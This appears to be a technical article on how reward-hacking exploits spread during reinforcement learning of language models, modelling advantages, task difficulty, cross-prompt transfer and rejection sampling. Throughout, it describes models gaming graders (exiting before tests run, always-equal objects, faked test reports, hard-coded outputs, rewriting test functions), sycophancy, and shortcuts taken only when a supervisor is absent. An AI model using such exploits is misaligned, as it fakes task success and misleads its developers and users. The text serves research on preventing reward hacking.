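On the easy prompt, an exploit has a 21% chance of being in a group where all the other rollouts succeed, in which case its advantage is zero. Averaged over all possible groups, its advantage is 0.28. On the hard prompt, the exploit is nearly always the only success in its group, so its advantage is 3.87, about 14 times as large.

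Suppose every prompt is hard and each occurrence raises the exploit's log-odds by 0.22, just enough for the exploit to become dominant by step 200 in the average run. If every prompt is easy instead, each occurrence raises the log-odds by only about 0.016, and the same formula predicts dominance after about 2,400 steps. This is an underestimate, because the formula ignores the reinforcement of honest solutions between occurrences. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, the hard ones account for 93% of the exploit's credit.

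Competition from the honest solution also works against exploits that sometimes fail. On the easy prompt, a failed attempt has an average advantage of −2.56, so an exploit that works half the time averages −1.1, and training makes it rarer. The exploit breaks even at a success rate of exactly 90%, the same as the honest solution's, because advantages within a group sum to zero and a rollout that succeeds as often as the others has an average advantage of zero. On the hard prompt, the exploit that works half the time averages +1.9, since a failed attempt has an advantage of zero when the rest of its group also fails.

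An exploit that earns less reward than the honest solution can still become more common, as long as it earns more than the group's average. In the medical chat experiment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, patients' questions came with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half of the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and only 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, yet it learned to agree with wrong suggestions.

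The reason is that the starting model answered only 25% of the questions in the standard training set correctly. A group of 16 answers might contain four correct ones, one that agrees with a wrong suggestion, and eleven that earn nothing. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.66, and the agreement still gets 0.51. Agreement has a positive advantage as long as the group's average reward is below 0.5.

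### Task difficulty in coding runs

The same researchers varied difficulty directly in the programming environment where the model can rewrite the test function. They built three training sets of 992 problems each, on which the starting model wrote correct programs 20%, 38% and 49% of the time, and ran each setting with ten random seeds. Without any countermeasure, the model ended up hacking in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking began about 70 steps later.

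Part of that gap comes from the definition of hacking. A run counts as hacking once exploits outnumber correct programs, which takes more exploits where correct programs are more common. But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because 40% of the runs on the easiest set never met it. In those runs, the honest solution may have improved enough to remain more common than exploits.

Honest solutions compete best at intermediate difficulty, where most groups contain both successes and failures. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends concentrating full-strength updates on problems where at least 80% of groups are mixed. For groups of 16, these are problems with honest success rates between about 10% and 90%. Below that range, honest solutions are often missing from the group. Zhou and colleagues add that rollouts for one prompt tend to fail in similar ways, so a group is less likely to contain an honest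 success than it would be if the rollouts were independent.

Difficulty can raise the base rate too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty and with exploits available. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Harder tasks can therefore make an exploit both more common at the start of training and more strongly reinforced. Developers control the difficulty when they filter tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute did for a run covered later.

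The order of the prompts also matters. Deng and colleagues found that the common choice of putting easy problems first made hacking dominant earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in the run, where correct programs are rarer and compete weakly with hacks the model has already discovered. They then used their simulator to choose four other orders of the same problems. In real runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four standard ones, and the rate of honest correct programs before hacking took over was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

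An early lead for the honest solution may not last. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases in coding runs. The model first tries to rewrite the tests and fails, then goes back to solving problems legitimately, and later returns to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This pattern fits the way training favors honest solutions over failed hacks but not over successful ones. A developer who sees hacking attempts disappear early in a run shouldn't assume they are gone for good.

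### A planted word against a visible task

Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the honest task while keeping the exploit the same. The model wrote short texts under up to nine rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. Its reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". Each difficulty setting had its own 100-step run.

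| Visible task | Visible score during the run | Steps until "silver" is in half of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Credit for passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

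The word spread fastest when the visible task was unreachable, somewhat more slowly when the model had already solved it, and slowest when the model could still improve. The advantage formula predicts most of this. If every response in a group gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the planted word makes their rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. If visible scores vary, much of the advantage goes to responses that follow the rules better, whether or not they contain "silver".

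The formula doesn't explain why growth was faster on the unreachable task than on the solved ones, since the visible score is flat in both cases. The reason may be that a response could still lose reward on a solved task by breaking the rule, while on the unreachable task there was no reward to lose. Surprisingly, the word also spread 19 steps sooner on the improvable task with more room for improvement. Prime Intellect gives a single time for each setting, so differences of ten or twenty steps may be due to chance.

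In another run, a rule that forbade the exploit made it spread more. Prime Intellect added a visible rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which banned "silver". The rule also banned many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped rising sooner and the hidden bonus became the main way to increase the reward. If the rule gives all-or-nothing credit, it also does little to penalize the exploit. A text about exercise that already contains "improve" or "have" has broken the rule, so adding "silver" doesn't lower its score further. Prime Intellect doesn't give a step count for this run, so we can't say how large the effect was.

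### Settling on a strategy before finding a better one

A model can also settle on an exploit because it never samples the honest solution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid games for studying safety problems. Some of these games have an observed reward, which training maximizes, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

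In the game Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, they reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would score about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could read the grid well enough to find the nearest reward at once, and they never sampled a full lap. With only four rollouts per group, a strategy that appears in 1% of attempts is present in only about 4% of groups, so it is seldom compared with other strategies.

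But completing laps may not have earned much more reward than the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum observed reward for completing laps at about 50, but the one model that reliably completed them, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model tested without training, earned 24. If that score is typical, the exploit and the honest solution earned nearly the same reward, and the more common one came to dominate, as expected from the plain gradient.

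In the game Absent Supervisor, a shortcut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Models of all four sizes learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, a narrower gap than in the smaller models.

Several changes failed to help. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole games left the results the same. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and showing the models ten past moves instead of two made no difference. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability across more tokens, had no effect on the exploits at a coefficient of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that randomness in single tokens rarely produces a sustained alternative strategy.

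The only run to escape was in a game where the agent must cross an island to reach a goal. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, because ending the game early avoided the penalty for each further move. The successful run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, found the goal and scored about 45, near the maximum, but other runs with the same settings did not.

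## How reinforcement on one prompt spreads to others

In the growth laws, the exploit had a single log-odds for the whole run, so an occurrence on any prompt made it more likely on all of them. Real runs train on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and reinforcing an exploit on one may make it much more likely on the others or hardly change its probability there. This transfer matters most for rare exploits, because no single prompt gets enough rollouts to produce one twice.

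### A simple model of transfer

Write ℓ_i for the exploit's log-odds on prompt i, and n_j for the number of reinforced occurrences on prompt j. Then

rise in ℓ_i = g · Σ_j c_ij · n_j

Here g is the push per occurrence on the prompt where the exploit occurred, and the transfer coefficient c_ij is the fraction of that push that carries over from prompt j to prompt i. A prompt's coefficient with itself is 1. If all the other coefficients are also 1, transfer is complete, which is the assumption behind the growth laws. If they are all 0, training changes the policy's behavior on each prompt only through that prompt's own rollouts.

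Suppose a run has 1,000 prompts and samples 16 rollouts per prompt in each pass over the data, and the exploit's rate is 1 in 10,000 on every prompt. Each pass of 16,000 rollouts produces 1.6 exploits on average. With complete transfer, reinforcing any of these exploits raises the rate on every prompt. Without transfer, a prompt's rate rises only when the exploit appears in its own 16 rollouts, which happens about once in 625 passes. The 51,200 rollouts in our running example would cover only 3.2 passes.

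| Transfer reaches | Useful occurrences per pass | In 3.2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| A family of 50 similar prompts | 0.08 (one per 12.5 passes) | 0.26 |
| Only the same prompt | 0.0016 (one per 625 passes) | 0.005 |

Real coefficients usually fall in between. If the coefficient between any two prompts is c, each occurrence raises the exploit's average log-odds by about c·g, where g is the push on the original prompt. We found earlier that the running example needs a push of about 0.22 for the average run to reach dominance by step 200. The push on the original prompt would therefore have to be about 0.44 if c is 0.5, and about 2.2 if c is 0.1.

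Even without transfer, an exploit can become dominant on prompts where it starts out common. In the earlier example, where the exploit appears in a tenth of attempts at one prompt in 1,000, a long enough run would make it dominant on that prompt, but its average rate across all prompts would level off at about 1 in 1,000. With strong transfer, the exploit's frequent occurrences on that prompt would also raise its log-odds on all the others.

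A developer can measure c with the test suggested earlier for g. After one update that reinforces a stored exploit, the developer measures the average rise in log-probability for other stored exploits on the same prompt and for stored exploits on different prompts. The ratio of the two rises is c.

### Why an update carries over

A plain gradient step on one rollout changes another rollout's log-probability in proportion to the inner product of their log-probability gradients. If the two gradients have equal length, the transfer coefficient is the cosine of the angle between them.

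*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits this inner product into two parts. The first comes from the model's last layer. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last layer has one row of weights for each token and multiplies that row by the feature vector to get the token's logit. Reinforcing a token adds a multiple of the current feature vector to that token's row, so the token's logit also rises in other contexts with similar feature vectors.

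Feature vectors are often similar even when the texts have little in common. Their average cosine similarity across distinct samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, so reinforcing a token in one context gives it some upward push in nearly every other context. These similarities aren't transfer coefficients, because the second part of the inner product comes from the layers below and depends much more on context.

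*Wrong the Same Way* directly measured the cosines between different problems' gradients in a transformer with 101,706 parameters. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the grader accepted both the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems, the gradients for that answer had an average cosine of 0.29 between problems. For the correct answers, which mostly differ from problem to problem, the average was 0.03.

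The coefficient of 0.29 applies to each of the other prompts, so their combined effect can be large. If the wrong answer is equally common on all 64 problems, the other 63 together contribute about 18 times as much to its growth on a given problem as that problem's own rollouts do.

### Training on a single prompt

Transfer is clearest when all the reinforcement comes from one prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem, sampling 1,024 rollouts of it at each step. Training on the best problem raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as training on 1,209 problems did. Although that problem was in geometry, accuracy rose from 37% to about 90% on algebra and from 24% to 84% on number theory. Accuracy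 on one set of non-mathematical reasoning questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from training on a single selected problem.

The model has to solve the training problem sometimes. On one problem that Wang and colleagues used, the starting model gave the accepted answer in 6.3% of 128 samples, and training brought its accuracy on that problem close to 100% within 100 steps. Two other problems almost never produced a reward, one because its answer key was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on them raised MATH500 accuracy by only 18 and 9 points, compared with about 30 or more for most problems.

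The reward contributed almost nothing to those smaller gains, so they need another explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with only an entropy bonus and no reward, and accuracy still rose to 63.4%. They found that for some problems, most of the improvement may come from fixing the format of the model's answers. But with the reward and no entropy bonus, accuracy reached 71.8%, so the reward alone was enough for most of the gain.

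If much of what spread was a habit of finishing answers in the right format, the experiment is weaker evidence about mathematical ability than it first appears. It is still good evidence about exploits, because an exploit such as ending the program early is also a habit that depends little on the problem's content.

Transfer from one prompt also has limits. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single puzzle, using either one it had solved in 5 of 16 attempts or one it had solved in 1 of 16. In both cases, accuracy rose quickly on that puzzle and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types. A puzzle that the model had never solved gave no signal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on one example mostly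 brings out abilities the model already has.

### Exploits that work word for word

Some exploits work unchanged on every problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute list three in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The program can exit with a success code before the tests run, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed". Other exploits have to be adapted to each problem, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, which requires the model to find that problem's test inputs and write a program that recognizes them.

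Exploits with fixed wording should transfer more strongly for two reasons. First, the reinforced tokens are the same each time. When one rollout ends a sorting program early and another does the same to a date parser, both updates reinforce the exit call but have little else in common, so their effects on the exit call add up. Second, the exploit is just as likely to succeed on a hard problem as on an easy one, so the attempts this encourages on other prompts also earn reward.

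A problem-specific exploit can still transfer as a strategy. The test values in a hard-coded program are useless on other problems, but a model can reuse the strategy of looking for test values and writing a chain of comparisons. Hard-coding came to dominate in the second environment of Deng and colleagues. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a similar case in training on software repositories, where models retrieved existing fixes from the version history or copied a working implementation left in a build folder. Models can search every repository in much the same way, even though they find different things. The exploit stops working once the developers remove the leftover files, as *Maco-RL* did.

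A behavior reinforced on some prompts can spread quickly to others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Training took 24 steps, and in the runs that learned to hack, almost every rollout was a hack by the end. The model trained on each problem only once, so reinforcement on the same problem can explain little or none of this rise. The exploits were not rare at the start, however, because the system prompt described both of them.

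### When many prompts reject the exploit

Transfer can also make an exploit less common. Suppose the exploit earns reward on a fraction u of the prompts and fails on the rest, and that the model passes a fraction V of its attempts on every prompt. Without normalization, the exploit's average advantage is 1 − V where it works and −V where it fails. If the exploit is equally common on all prompts and transfer is complete, its average push is proportional to

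u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So the exploit becomes more common only if it works on a larger fraction of prompts than the model's current pass rate. For example, an exploit that works on 30% of prompts becomes more common while the model passes 20% of its attempts. If the model then learns to solve more prompts honestly and its pass rate rises to 50%, transfer starts to push the exploit's frequency down, including on the prompts where it works. Dividing by the standard deviation in large groups changes the size of this push but not its direction.

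*Wrong the Same Way* derives a more general version of this condition, in which u is the share of the exploit's occurrences, weighted by transfer, that fall on prompts where it works. A model that tries the exploit only on those prompts therefore avoids the penalty.

The multiplication experiment tested the effect by changing how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of accepted wrong answers per problem fixed. At the start, accepted wrong answers made up about 13% of the rewarded answers. After training with exact gradients, this share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. The 16% figure is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. The contrast was much clearer with sampled GRPO in groups of 8, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and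 rose by 66 points with a shared one.

To check that shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the share of wrong answers no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, using separate copies reduced its share by 9 points.

In another version, the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and the only thing that varied was which problems the grader accepted it on. The shared model suppressed the answer more than independent learning did unless the grader accepted it on every problem, even when the grader accepted it on half of them. This fits the condition above, since the pass rate soon rose well above one half.

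These experiments used two-digit answers and a tiny model, and the researchers had used supervised training to plant the wrong answers at a rate of 3%. The effect also depended on the learning rate. With Adam, the two highest learning rates amplified even a wrong answer that was accepted on only one problem, but accuracy also collapsed.

The number of errors a grader makes is a poor guide to which ones to fix first. *Wrong the Same Way* planted one wrong answer shared across problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem, then removed either the shared answer or all the separate ones. Each fix removed the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the separate ones removed. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

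### Twenty-six exploits, each with its own grader

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a smaller version of the environment used for its importance-sampling estimates. This version offered little opportunity for transfer. It had about 750 programming problems, each with a hint and one of 26 flawed graders, and each grader was open to a different exploit. The exploits ranged from adding a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs the grader used to compute the expected outputs.

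EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different hyperparameters. Hacking grew very slowly or not at all unless EleutherAI prompted the model to look for hacks. EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the flawed grader's reward and a secure grader's reward. In the run it shows, this gap rose a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of the gap came from honest but buggy programs that the flawed graders wrongly accepted.

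To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low unprompted rate is why it learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning. In the importance-sampling experiment, EleutherAI again fine-tuned GPT-OSS on some exploit types and tested it on others, where its exploit rate reached 61%.

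The design of the environment may explain as much as the choice of model. With 750 problems and 26 types of exploit, each exploit works on about 29 problems, or 4% of them. By the condition above, transfer would discourage an exploit as soon as the model passed more than 4% of its attempts, unless the model learned to use that exploit only where the hint called for it. Looking for a flaw in the grader is the one habit that could help on every problem, and it is more abstract than any of the 26 exploits.

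Other runs support this explanation. In *Steering RL Training*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hack within about 100 steps in an environment where one exploit, rewriting the test function, worked on every problem. So Qwen models can spread an exploit across prompts when the same one works everywhere. But the runs also differed in how common the exploits were at the start, and EleutherAI did not report reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS in the same environment, so we can't completely separate the two explanations.

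Reward hacking can also spread between quite different tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit the reward in one domain and tested it in others. Training on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two increases are about equal in percentage points, but the second is larger in log-odds, at 2.2 compared with 0.9.

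### A reward for one personality

The best-documented case of transfer in a commercial model involved ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, for which a system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

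OpenAI audited the reward for the Nerdy personality by comparing rollouts for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward scored rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it.

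For a rare behavior, an equal proportional rise means an equal rise in log-odds, so the transfer coefficient from Nerdy prompts to other prompts was close to 1. This is compatible with the high concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, because if the word starts out far more common under one prompt and training multiplies its frequency by the same factor everywhere, most mentions will still come from that prompt. A developer who looks only at where a behavior is most common could therefore miss that it is growing just as fast elsewhere.

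The creature words could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, without any transfer during reinforcement learning. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which makes the model more likely to imitate whatever they contain, whether or not a reward favored it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

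The comparison of samples with and without the Nerdy prompt is evidence of transfer during reinforcement learning. The increase from one model to the next could have come from this transfer or from reuse, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. Reuse can raise a rare exploit's base rate at the start of the next training run, even if the first run ended before the exploit became common.

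OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against creature metaphors to its coding tool, Codex.

### Reinforcement under one system prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of spread in a controlled setting. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where it could hack by rewriting the test function. Every training prompt began with the same system prompt, called "Programmer". They measured hacking under that prompt and three others, including one that forbade hacking. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a hack, with accuracy under the training prompt in the last column.

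| Training | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Hacking forbidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 49.8 | 41.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only when there is no system prompt | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

The exploit was about as common under the prompt that forbade it as under the training prompt, so transfer was again nearly complete.

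How far a behavior spreads depends partly on the system prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues used supervised learning to fine-tune 120 models across four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, and 15 system prompts. The less the training prompt changed the model's internal activations, compared with no system prompt, the further the behavior tended to spread. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the size of this change and how confined the behavior was to its training prompt was 0.72.

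By this account, goblin mentions should have spread less from a distinctive character like Nerdy than from a generic prompt. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training without a system prompt makes later behaviors spread further. After earlier goblin training without a system prompt, the gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The goblin words may have spread in OpenAI's models partly because those models had already trained under many other prompts.

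In the last two rows of the table, transfer suppresses an exploit. The usual KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, kept hacking at zero but also removed most of the accuracy gain. Its effect on hacking was much stronger than the one-prompt formula predicts. Zhao and colleagues' proposed penalty applies only to responses written without a system prompt, yet it also almost eliminated hacking under the Programmer prompt, and it kept most of the accuracy gain.

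The same kind of penalty worked differently in supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacks, where it cut hacking under other system prompts from about 70% to 11% but left it at 74% under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised examples teach the exploit directly, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce it only after the model samples it. A penalty that makes the exploit less likely under one prompt would then also leave fewer occurrences to reinforce under another.

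## When training keeps only the successes: rejection sampling and expert iteration

Some training methods don't compute advantages at all. They sample many attempts, throw away the failures, and fine-tune the model on the successes as though a person had written them. Developers call this rejection sampling, or expert iteration when they repeat it:

1. Sample n attempts at each training prompt from the current model.
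2. Score the attempts and keep the ones that earn the reward.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept attempts with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the log-probability of every token in them.
4. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

A single round can use more rollouts than a whole policy-gradient run. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled each of about 7,500 grade-school math questions 96 times per round, so one round drew roughly 700,000 rollouts. An exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 70 times.

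### From board games to language models

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which describes training a neural network to play the board game Hex. The "expert" was a search program that simulated 10,000 games before each move, and the network learned to imitate its choices. The improved network then guided the next search. The search gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried, so it can find a strong move that the network would almost never play.

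Language-model versions of expert iteration usually have no search. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a version that only samples from the model and filters the results. A rare behavior must therefore come from the model's own distribution, as in policy-gradient training.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a partial way around this. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own correct reasoning, but the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. They then put the correct answer in the prompt for each problem it failed, sampled reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before fine-tuning. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. The same method could teach an exploit that the model would never sample unaided, if the sampling prompts revealed a flaw in the grader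 and the training prompts omitted it.

Two later methods filter samples differently. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST, 2023) raises the reward threshold in successive fine-tuning steps. RAFT (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), introduced for training on human preferences, keeps the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt. Denison and colleagues also trained some of their models by expert iteration.

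Developers now often combine filtering with policy gradients. *EvolveSearch* (2025) trains a search agent by reinforcement learning, fine-tunes the base model on high-reward rollouts with many tool calls, then starts the next round of reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. *PhysProver* (2026) ran GRPO on a theorem prover after rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts, and overall accuracy stayed at 35.6%.

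### The share formula

Let p be the exploit's probability and V the overall success rate, meaning the fraction of all rollouts that earn the reward. If the exploit always earns the reward, its share of the kept set is

share = p / V

Singh and colleagues give the general version, in which a response's probability in the kept set is proportional to its reward times its probability under the model. If the grader accepts a fraction a of the exploit's attempts, the exploit makes up a·p/V of the kept set, where p is its probability under the model and V is the model's average reward. For an exploit that is always rewarded, a is 1, so a model that imitates the kept set exactly will produce it 1/V times as often after one round.

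Suppose the model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and exploits the grader in 0.01%. Then V is 1.01%, and the exploit makes up 0.99% of the kept set. If the running example drew all its 51,200 rollouts in one round, it would keep about 512 honest solutions and 5 exploits. The exploit's log-odds rise from −9.2 among all rollouts to −4.6 in the kept set, halfway to even odds.

If no other rollouts succeed, the kept set contains only the exploit. Even if the exploit appears only once in a million rollouts, the round then fine-tunes the model on that single example.

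### Why the amplification stops, and when it doesn't

If the model learns to reproduce the solutions kept in the first round perfectly, every attempt in the second round succeeds, V is 1, and the exploit stays at 0.99%. The filter treats all successes alike, so there is still one exploit for every hundred honest solutions. The natural gradient also preserves this ratio.

But imitating honest solutions may not make the model good at producing them, especially if the next round uses new prompts. Suppose fine-tuning changes only how often the model tries each approach, and honest attempts keep succeeding at a fixed rate s. Each round then multiplies the exploit's odds by 1/s. The table starts from an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000 and assumes that each round samples enough exploits to be representative.

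| Success rate of honest attempts | Exploit's share after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.20% | 3.8% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Most real runs should fall between these two cases, because training improves honest attempts without making them perfect. Runs also use few rounds. Singh and colleagues used up to three on competition mathematics, and Havrilla and colleagues used two to five. In the second case, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 dominates within three rounds only if honest attempts succeed less than about 5% of the time.

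### Best-of-n selection

A pass-or-fail reward gives a natural cutoff, but a score from a reward model doesn't. Methods such as RAFT therefore keep the best of n responses to each prompt. The kept response can show the exploit only if at least one of the n does, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p

Best-of-n selection multiplies a behavior's rate by at most n per round. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply the same limit for any single response. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16. One round of best-of-16 therefore can't raise an exploit's rate from 1 in 10,000 to one half, which takes a divergence of at least 3.9.

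Several rounds of selection can make a rare exploit common. If the exploit always outscores everything else and the model imitates the kept responses exactly, four rounds of best-of-16 raise the exploit's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to 0.16%, 2.5%, 34% and then 99.9%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round of best-of-4,096.

If the exploit only ties with honest solutions and the software picks among the winners at random, the multiplier is

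(1 − (1 − V)^n) / V

The multiplier is close to n when successes are much rarer than one per prompt, and close to 1/V when most prompts have several. For n = 16 and V = 20%, it is 4.9. The multiplier cannot exceed n because prompts where every attempt failed still contribute a response. Dropping those prompts removes the limit, and the multiplier returns to 1/V.

Ranking also ignores how much better the top response is. If 15 responses tie and the sixteenth earns an extra 0.01 for a formatting trick, the sixteenth ranks first. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the sixteenth about as large an advantage as a bigger reward gap would.

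Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with n set to 8, 16 and 32. Average reward rose from 0.77 before training to 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 respectively. Each doubling of n added less than 0.1 to the reward but doubled the maximum factor by which a rare exploit could grow in one round.

### How the selection rules change an exploit's share

Developers rarely keep every success, because easy prompts would otherwise fill the training set. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem but kept at most 10. Such a cap gives more weight to hard prompts, where an exploit competes with the fewest other successes.

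Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and only the exploit succeeds on the other half. The exploit appears in 1 in 10,000 attempts on both kinds of prompt, and the developer samples 32 attempts per prompt.

| Rule | Exploit's share of the kept set |
|---|---|
| Keep every success | 0.022% |
| Keep at most 10 per prompt | 0.043% |
| Keep one per prompt, if any succeeded | 0.33% |

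The third rule gives the exploit 15 times the share that the first does, from the same rollouts.

Removing duplicates has a similar effect. One of the models that Havrilla and colleagues tested produced an average of only 3.7 different correct solutions per question in 96 samples. If 30 of the 96 were correct and one more was an exploit, deduplication would raise the exploit's share of the successes on that question from about 3% to 21%. Once an exploit is common, deduplication reduces its share, since identical copies count once. This reduction applies only when the entire responses are identical, so it would not affect a program that ends early after a different first line each time.

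Raising the threshold at each step, as ReST does, lowers V and so favors anything that still scores above the threshold. An exploit that always earns the maximum score benefits the most. Singh and colleagues note that when rewards are either 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same responses.

The exploit's new rate also depends on how closely the model imitates the kept set. A few gradient steps move the model only part of the way, so the rate will usually be somewhere between p and p/V. Many developers also restart from the original model in each round, which limits how far the weights can drift, but the exploit can still persist through the data. Havrilla and colleagues describe a version that adds each round's kept attempts to those from earlier rounds, so one exploit that passes the filter stays in the training set for the rest of the run.

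### How this differs from a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter follows from the policy-gradient formula. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, R · ∇ log π is zero for every failure and equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for every success. The appendix of *DeepSeekMath* uses this to put the methods in one framework, where they differ in the source of the samples and the coefficient on each token's gradient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, while in rejection sampling it is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest.

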